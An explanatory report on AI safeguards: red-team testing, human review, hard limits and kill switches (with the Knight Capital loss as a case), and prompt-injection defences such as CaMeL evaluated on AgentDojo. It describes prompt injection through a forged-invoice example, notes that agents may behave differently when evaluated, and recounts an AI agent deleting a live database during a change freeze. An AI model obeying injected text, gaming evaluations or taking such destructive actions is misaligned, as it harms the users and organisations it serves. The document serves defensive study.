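# Red-team testing, human review and segmented deployment as safeguards for AI in finance, health and national security

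## What the three safeguards are and how their effect is measured

Banks, hospitals, insurers and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions where a mistake can kill people or lose large sums of money. An AI system learns its behaviour from data, so its makers cannot predict every way it will go wrong. Organisations that depend on such systems commonly rely on three safeguards. In red-team testing, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the faults. In human-in-the-loop review, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. Segmented deployment uses technical boundaries to limit which data, tools and other systems the AI system can reach.

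The three safeguards act at different points between a fault and the damage it does. Red-team testing removes previously unknown faults before the system goes into use. Human review stops individual wrong outputs that the system still produces. Segmented deployment limits how far an error can spread, and how much damage it can do, if testing and review both miss it.

### Red-team testing

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence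 red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses the same wording and adds that dedicated teams usually do the work with "adversarial methods".

Red-team testing differs from ordinary testing because it is adversarial. An ordinary test runs the system on a sample of typical cases and counts the right answers, for example by checking whether a fraud detector flags the fraudulent payments in last year's records. A red team looks for the payment that nobody thought to put in the sample. An audit compares a system and its paperwork with a law, contract or policy, so a system can pass an audit even if a determined attacker could break it. People often confuse these terms. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology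 criticizes this confusion in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, which describes red-teaming as one phase of a broader testing process. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, likewise treats it as a subset of testing and evaluation. A vendor's statement that experts red-teamed a product therefore does not show how well the product does its daily work.

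What the red team attacked also matters. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish tests of the model alone from tests of the whole system, which includes the model, its data, its users and the software around it. They think current practice focuses too much on the model. A medical model that answers every question well in isolation can still do harm if the hospital's software gives it the wrong patient's record.

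Once a fault is found, somebody has to repair it and check that the repair works and has broken nothing else. Without that step, Majumdar and colleagues write, the exercise is merely "performative". In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, competing programs searched real software for planted security flaws without human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that they found 54 of 63 flaws (86 per cent) and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. They therefore repaired about 58 per cent of the planted flaws. The contest concerned ordinary software, but in AI systems too, finding faults lowers the error rate in use only if they are repaired.

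### Review before an action and supervision during it

Human-in-the-loop review is closely related to human-on-the-loop supervision, in which the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the reviewer to a gate, because nothing happens without the reviewer's approval, and the supervisor to a switch, because the action goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. They argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two, although a well-known scale of automation levels places "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the computer acts unless the human objects in time", as though the difference were a small one of degree. By their distinction, a bank officer who has ten minutes to cancel a payment is supervising, even if the bank calls it review.

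One person can hold several roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. A person can control the braking only by setting limits beforehand. Someone who reads the logs a day later can correct only future decisions.

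How quickly a decision must be made often determines which form of human review is possible. Ghanem points out that people cannot approve each action when decisions must come faster than a competent person can review them. The remaining options are to supervise the automated action or not to automate it, and supervision is of little use without a kill switch, a control that stops the system at once.

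According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), human review catches an error only if the relevant information reaches the reviewer, and the reviewer notices the warning sign, interprets it correctly, and has both the authority and a practical way to intervene. The best-known reason for failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own, and approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

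The useful measure of a reviewer or check is its catch rate, the share of an AI system's errors that it stops, which can be anywhere from zero to one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". That is a claim about what counts as oversight, and it probably overstates the practical case, because even a bored reviewer may stop a glaring mistake.

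### Segmented deployment

Boundaries matter most for AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. An agent might read incoming mail, look up a customer's account and issue a refund. Unlike a plain chatbot, which answers one request at a time, an agent pursues a goal over many steps. A small early error can therefore grow into a high-impact action, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains.

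Agents also make prompt injection, an existing weakness of language models, more dangerous. Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input that makes the system follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Qi and colleagues note that prompt injection may cause a chatbot to give a misleading answer, but with an agent that has tools it can lead to stolen data or an action that nobody can undo. Some system designs resist prompt injection, but input filters only partly reduce the risk.

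The standard response in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits all of that access, which lets them alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. If the agent had held only the permissions needed for the current purchase, the intruder would have gained far less access. Segmentation also isolates systems from each other, so that an intruder who controls one agent cannot move on to others. The agencies advise denying agents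 write access to the logs to protect the record of what the agents did.

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software outside the AI enforces and the AI cannot change, so unlike an instruction, it does not depend on the AI's compliance. Ghanem recounts a 2025 trial of a coding platform in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes, which was only an instruction. The data was restored from a stored snapshot. The vendor then imposed a hard limit by separating development data from live data. It also improved the means of undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

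Two other practices resemble segmented deployment. Staged release means widening an AI system's users, tasks or independence step by step as evidence of safety accumulates; the six agencies recommend it separately from isolation. It controls when use expands but does little to restrict what the system can access, since a system with ten trial users may have access to everything while one with ten million may be tightly confined. In shadow mode, an organisation runs the AI on real inputs but does not act on its outputs. The outputs cannot harm a customer or patient during that time, but this protection ends when the organisation starts using them. Shadow mode also produces a record of the AI's answers alongside the decisions people made without seeing them.

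### A simple model of harm

A rough formula shows how the safeguards combine:

expected loss = number of actions × error rate after testing × share of errors that reviewers miss × average loss that the boundaries allow

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, an organisation's AI takes 100,000 actions a year. Without any safeguard, 0.5 per cent of the actions are wrong, and these 500 errors cost an average of 10,000 dollars each, or 5 million dollars a year in total. Red-team testing and the repairs that follow remove 40 per cent of the errors, reviewers catch 70 per cent of the rest, and a hard limit on the size of each transaction cuts the average loss per error to 1,000 dollars. The last column shows the same organisation with reviewers who catch only 20 per cent.

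| | No safeguards | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors after testing | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Errors after review | 500 | 90 | 240 |
| Average loss per error | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total loss | $5,000,000 | $90,000 | $240,000 |

The limit reduces the loss most in this example, dividing it by ten. Good reviewers divide it by a little over three, and poor ones by 1.25. The limit also reduces the damage from poor reviewing. Without it, the fall in the catch rate from 70 to 20 per cent would have raised the loss from 900,000 to 2.4 million dollars. The example does not show that limits are always the strongest safeguard, because the ranking depends on made-up numbers. In medicine, a wrong diagnosis may have no equivalent of a transaction cap, and the last factor is then the number of people harmed.

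The formula doesn't count the correct actions that reviewers block, the delays they cause, or the legitimate large transactions that limits stop. An average can also hide a catastrophic loss. Ninety losses of 1,000 dollars and one loss of 90,000 dollars give the same total, but with larger sums an organisation may survive the first pattern and not the second. Ghanem therefore considers reversibility the most important property of an action, because an error that someone can quickly undo causes only a manageable loss.

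A more serious difficulty is that the factors influence one another. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers were told how often drafts contained a wrong financial figure, then given drafts to review. The lower the stated error rate, the less they checked; at 2 per cent, three in four checked nothing. The experiment used a single AI model and is not direct evidence about people, but it shows how one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose the organisation above improves its testing so that it removes 80 per cent of the errors instead of 40, leaving only 100. If the reviewers relax in response and their catch rate drops from 70 to 20 per cent, 80 errors get through, hardly fewer than the 90 before.

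### When the AI and the reviewer fail together

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch one error as another, but some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose that 10,000 of the same 100,000 actions are hard cases, and that they account for 240 of the 300 remaining errors. Reviewers miss 25 per cent of the errors in easy cases and 75 per cent of those in hard cases. Averaged over all actions, their miss rate is still 30 per cent, so the simple model still predicts that 90 errors escape. The actual number is 195, with 15 from the easy cases and 180 from the hard ones.

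Ghanem gives the general form. Let $b$ be the probability that the AI errs on a given case and $t$ the probability that the reviewer would miss that error. Both vary from case to case. The probability that an error occurs and escapes is then

$$P_{\text{escape}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

where $E$ is the average over cases and $\mathrm{Cov}$, the covariance, is positive when the two probabilities rise and fall together. In the example the product of the averages accounts for 90 errors and the covariance for the other 105. The idea goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, who in 1985 analysed computer programs written separately to the same specification. A year later Knight and Leveson put 27 such programs through a million tests each and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

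How often people and AI systems make the same errors depends on the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, had people and four AI models judge 999 images and measured how closely their correct answers overlapped. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical patterns of success, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. A human reviewer was thus a more independent check than another AI, though not a fully independent one. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

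A human reviewer and an AI can also come to share errors when one sees the other's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. The clinician's answer can also influence the AI's. In another trial the paper cites, when the AI answered after the clinician, it repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 per cent of 58 sampled cases; when it answered first, the figure was 3 per cent. Such an answer largely repeats the clinician's, so it is of little use to a hospital as a second opinion. Ghanem, like Amoei and colleagues, therefore wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

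Amoei and colleagues also propose that each hospital, before adopting a tool, measure how often its clinicians and the AI are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians diagnose without the AI, the AI diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators score both. In their illustrative figures for 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0 per cent, only the AI in 6.0 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. The total error rates are therefore 9.5 per cent for the clinician and 7.5 per cent for the AI. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, about half the 1.5 per cent in the example. The clinician is wrong in a fifth of the cases the AI gets wrong, compared with 9.5 per cent of all cases.

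This test requires a large sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, rejecting a tool if its overlap exceeds 1.2 times the figure expected from independent errors, and requiring enough cases to be confident of the result. A pair whose errors really are independent would pass only 3 per cent of the time with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of the time with 20,000. Few hospitals can have experts adjudicate 20,000 diagnoses, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital's own cases.

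### Ranking the evidence

Organisations offer different kinds of evidence that their safeguards work. The weakest is a written policy, which shows what someone intended but not what people do in practice. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

Test results are better because they provide evidence about the error rate. But they hold only for the conditions of the test, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents built on language models may behave differently while being evaluated. Testing the AI alone also doesn't measure the share of errors that the human reviewer catches.

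Figures on agreement between the AI and its reviewers rank a step higher because they come from the two working together, but they are easy to misread. In the invented organisation, 300 of 100,000 actions are wrong after testing. A perfect reviewer would agree with the AI on 99.7 per cent of actions, while one who approves everything unread would agree on 100 per cent. High agreement can therefore occur with excellent review or with no review at all. The figure becomes informative only when someone has measured the AI's error rate separately and can compare it with the override rate.

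Planting errors measures the catch rate directly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two established examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images and counts how many the screeners spot, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the testers know. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work inside the leading AI companies.

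Such tests can overstate how well reviewers perform, since people who suspect a test behave differently. The results also depend on which errors are planted. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed that weakness, and Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and the AI can also make the measured miss rate too low. If the testers in the invented organisation spread their planted errors evenly over all actions, they would measure a miss rate of 30 per cent, but the reviewer misses 195 of the AI's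 own 300 errors, or 65 per cent. Ghanem proposes reporting the ratio of the two rates, here about 2.2, as a measure of how far reviewer and machine fail together.

The strongest evidence is data on harm itself, such as missed cancers, deaths or money lost. Gaube and colleagues include such outcomes in their definition of human oversight, judging its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Measuring a safeguard's effect on outcomes requires a comparison group. If a bank's losses fall in the year after it introduces human review, the cause may be the review, a quieter market or a change in which customers the AI serves. Comparison with a similar group of transactions without the review, ideally chosen at random, separates these explanations. Outcome studies also need time and many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if a serious harm occurs in about 1 per cent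 of cases, the expected number of events in a study of 1,000 cases is only ten, enough to detect the problem but too few to measure it precisely. And because an outcome reflects every factor in the formula, a study that introduces testing, review and limits together can show that the package reduced harm without showing which part did so.

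## Automated trading: limits and kill switches outside the algorithm

Programs that trade shares can send more than a thousand orders a second, so nobody can approve each one. Most of the protection has to come from limits on how much damage a faulty program can do. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because its limits did not stop a faulty program. That program followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but the case still matters for AI because a hard limit acts on the orders a program sends, however the program chose them.

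### How Knight lost 460 million dollars

The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.

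Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on again.

From 27 July a technician copied the new code onto the router's eight servers, a few at a time, and missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Unlike a staged release, the early steps could give little evidence of how the servers would handle orders for the exchange's programme, because the programme had not begun.

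From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg.

That server received 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes the router turned them into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

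Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool showed only completed trades, and its figures lagged in heavy trading. It could not block new trades and raised no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

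### The checks an order must pass

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders there under the broker's name. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems have to make several checks:

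1. Price: a bid far above the current market price, for instance, is probably a mistake.
2. Size: the order, or a burst of orders over a short period, must stay within a set quantity.
3. Duplication: the system must block orders that appear to repeat earlier ones.
4. Credit and capital: the order must not take the customer, or the broker as a whole, over a total set in advance.

The broker also needs controls for other legal requirements, such as the rules on selling borrowed shares.

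The broker must keep these checks under its own direct control. Otherwise a customer in a hurry could loosen them, or a trading program's designers could build them into the software they are supposed to restrain. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker, if that customer is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account.

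The third and fourth checks matter most in a case like Knight's. A child order can have a normal price and a modest size and still be wrong, because the customer's parent order is already complete. Knight had a price control, but it did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Another part of its systems had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

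The SEC found failures under every main part of the rule:

| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | No adequate check on orders leaving the router, such as a comparison with the orders entering it |
| Block orders that exceed firm-wide capital limits | No link between such limits and the systems that sent orders |
| Manage the risks of market access | No second check on new code in the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
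| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Review regularly whether the controls work | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in the router |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance each year | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied |

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year, and its compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. Their assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders.

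Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, how it installed new code and whether its capital limits blocked orders automatically. According to the SEC's order, a double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That is plausible, but a working capital limit would also have limited the damage from many other mistakes that a double-check would not have caught.

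### How a limit and its delay determine the loss

The following illustration uses invented figures that roughly resemble Knight's. A faulty program builds up unwanted positions at a steady 150 million dollars a minute, and getting rid of them costs 7 per cent of their value. The firm sets an exposure limit of 300 million dollars, and software blocks all further orders once it finds that the total has reached the limit. If $c$ is the cost of disposal as a share of the position, $L$ the limit, $r$ the rate of growth and $d$ the time between checks, then

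$$\text{largest loss} = c\,(L + r d)$$

The term $rd$ is the position the program builds up if it crosses the limit just after one check and keeps trading until the next.

| When the software checks the total | Largest position | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before every order | $300 million | $21 million |
| Every minute | $450 million | $31.5 million |
| Every ten minutes | $1.8 billion | $126 million |
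| Never; staff stop the program after 45 minutes | $6.75 billion | $472.5 million |

Halving the limit would halve the loss if every order were checked first, but would save only 10.5 million of the 126 million dollars if checks ran every ten minutes, because most of the loss occurs during the delay. Stopping early probably saves more than a steady 7 per cent implies, since a large position usually costs more per share to unwind.

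Knight had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders, so it could only help if a person noticed the breach and acted. Automatically enforcing a limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, which is the usual argument against tight limits.

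### Kill switches and market-wide halts

A kill switch can stop a program that its limits have not caught. Some switches are automatic and others wait for a person, whose time to recognise the problem and decide becomes part of $d$. Knight had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router. A kill switch also leaves the firm holding whatever the program has already bought, and it can cut off good orders along with bad ones. Stopping is still simpler for a trading program than for an industrial plant that needs a fallback controller to keep running safely. The case for kill switches at individual firms rests largely on this kind of reasoning and on failures like Knight's, rather than on comparisons between firms with and without them.

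A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day. The pause gives people time to check the news, correct errors and find buyers.

The main objection is that an approaching halt may speed up selling. Investors who fear they won't be able to sell later may sell now, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In the mathematical model of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, a circuit breaker narrows the day's price range but makes the market more volatile and a halt more likely.

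China's experience in January 2016 fits the objection. Its new breaker paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended it. Defenders of circuit breakers can reply that the two thresholds were too close together, so after the first pause the market had very little further to fall before it closed. They can also point to March 2020, when the US breaker halted trading on four days as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that those halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

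Neither episode is enough to show whether trading halts speed up selling or calm the market. Halts happen on days that already have bad news, so fast selling just before a halt may be a response to the news, and the market might have calmed down afterwards without the halt. The evidence for a pre-trade limit is more direct, because an order the software blocks cannot add to the firm's position.

### The Bank of England and AI traders

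In 2026 the Bank of England considered what controls AI traders would need. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It said it was already running scenarios and simulations focused on "herding", in which many traders trade in the same direction at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

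In *Agents of change*, a speech that June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability asked whether markets need guardrails comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash (Breeden, 2026). She posed this as a research question and did not propose a design. She also doubted that a human in the loop could realistically cover every action an AI agent takes. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch in advance of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

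These controls prepare for a problem that has mostly not arrived. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), trading firms use their more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk work, partly because they find it hard to predict and limit what such systems will do when market conditions change. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, that asked financial firms about AI agents of all kinds. Of the respondents, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

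Someone would also have to be able to tell when to use a kill switch for AI trading. In its July report, the Bank asks whether regulators have the visibility, indicators and means of intervention to contain the combined effects of many models. To halt only AI traders, regulators would have to know which orders came from AI.

### When many firms' models act alike

A limit on one firm caps that firm's position, but not the total across firms. Suppose 50 firms each have an exposure limit of $300 million and each trades $200 million of the same share, so none breaches its limit. If each firm independently has an even chance of buying or selling, most of the trades offset one another and the typical imbalance is about $1.4 billion. If all 50 use models that reach the same conclusion, the imbalance is $10 billion. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made a similar point in November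 when, as Business Quarter reported, it warned that AI agents could drain deposits and investments faster even if each one worked as intended.

There is some experimental evidence that AI models trade alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. They measured how similarly the models traded after excluding the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests traded more alike. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a regulator could not rely on a mix of suppliers to prevent similar trading.

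The mathematics is close to that of reviewers who share blind spots. If $N$ traders each have a residual (the part left after the response to the price gap) with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two residuals is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021), so about half the variance would remain however many such models traded.

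Acting alike is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same misleading commentary, which claimed the share was worth less than the correct value displayed. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times its baseline. One model traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was neutral.

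The simulation was small, with three runs per condition, and each market contained only one kind of language model. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result shows what a shared error can do, but not how often one would arise in real markets. In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, launched a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study such behaviour more closely. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to compare language models with rule-based portfolio managers and find out which conditions make their decisions more alike.

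Traders using similar strategies can already amplify a fall in prices without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to make similar trades in government bonds, and that their selling contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Limits at individual firms can add to such selling if they force many firms to reduce their positions at the same time.

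A market-wide halt acts on all firms' trading at once, which is why Breeden's question goes beyond controls at each firm. But a halt triggered only by price cannot distinguish a shared error from a correct reaction to bad news. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the share's true value fell by a quarter in a single step. A breaker set at 20 per cent would have interrupted the models while they were moving the price to its new true value.

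## Separating a language model from the tools and data it uses

Limits on a trading program work because software can count shares and dollars without judging whether a trade is wise. An AI agent that reads a company's email and pays its bills is harder to limit, because it has to be able to send money, and a cap on each payment won't stop an ordinary-sized payment to a thief. The software that enforces the agent's limits therefore also has to track where the details of a payment came from.

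### Why protection has to come from outside the model

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the material it has to work on, such as an email to summarise, as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. But the marks are also text that the model has to interpret, and the training reduces the chance that it will follow those instructions without eliminating it.

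Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that pastes a customer's text into a database command may run part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Willison knows of no equally reliable way to make a language model follow one kind of text and treat another only as material to work on.

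Many defences still depend on a model's judgement. Some developers train the agent's model to resist outside instructions, while others add a filter that removes or marks suspicious text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that such methods generally rely on learned behaviour and so give no hard guarantee. Willison considers even a 99 per cent detection rate a failure, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. If each email independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

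### How CaMeL handles an invoice

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a different kind of defence called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which assumes that outside text may fool a model and limits what can happen if it does. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two language models. A planner receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees outside text. A reader, which DeepMind calls the quarantined model, processes the outside text but has no tools.

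CaMeL adds two pieces of ordinary software. The first, an interpreter, runs the planner's program line by line and calls the tools. It also attaches a record to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The second is a policy, a short piece of code that checks these records before each tool call and allows or refuses the call.

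Suppose an office manager types "Pay the invoice that Marlow Paper emailed on Monday", but the email is forged and contains a thief's account number.

1. The planner reads the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the email, has the reader extract the account number and the amount, and pays that amount to that account.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and records that its contents came from outside the company.
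3. The reader extracts the thief's account number. The interpreter records that this number derives from the email.
4. The program reaches the payment. The policy forbids payments to a recipient that came from outside text, so the interpreter refuses to call the payment tool.

The planted number passes through the first three steps and fails at the fourth. A hidden order to make a second payment would fail sooner, because the planner never reads the email and the reader cannot call the payment tool. Willison's original pattern would also have stopped that order, but it could still have paid the thief because it did not track where the account number came from. DeepMind's researchers pointed out this flaw, and Willison agreed.

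In this example the policy would also block a genuine invoice, because the real account number arrives by email too. CaMeL can track where a number came from but can't check whether it is correct. The company could allow payments to accounts on its list of approved suppliers and require a person's approval for any other account. Willison describes a similar arrangement for email addresses. The amount would still come from the email, so the company would need to check it separately, for example against the purchase order. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter policy, which forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text.

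CaMeL applies its policies only when a tool is about to be called, so a long task may run for some time before the interpreter refuses its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It sends any path that would break a rule back to the planner, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because it simplifies loops and so considers some paths that could never occur.

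### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers commonly test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a chat service and a travel agency. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, it currently contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue. The benchmark inserts the attacker's text into the data that the agent's tools return, then scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

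*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in DeepMind's own tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the two attacks that succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, a case that CaMeL's designers place outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack.

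Later tests by other researchers confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 per cent) when nobody was attacking it. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 and also kept successful attacks rare. Of the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran on the same 97 tasks without CaMeL, four completed between 73 and 89 per cent. The models and set-ups differ, so comparing these figures gives only a rough idea of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

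Garby and colleagues traced much of the loss to the policies. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL with its policies on blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5 per cent of the tasks. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks got through. Many tasks require the agent to act on information from an outside file, which a strict policy forbids.

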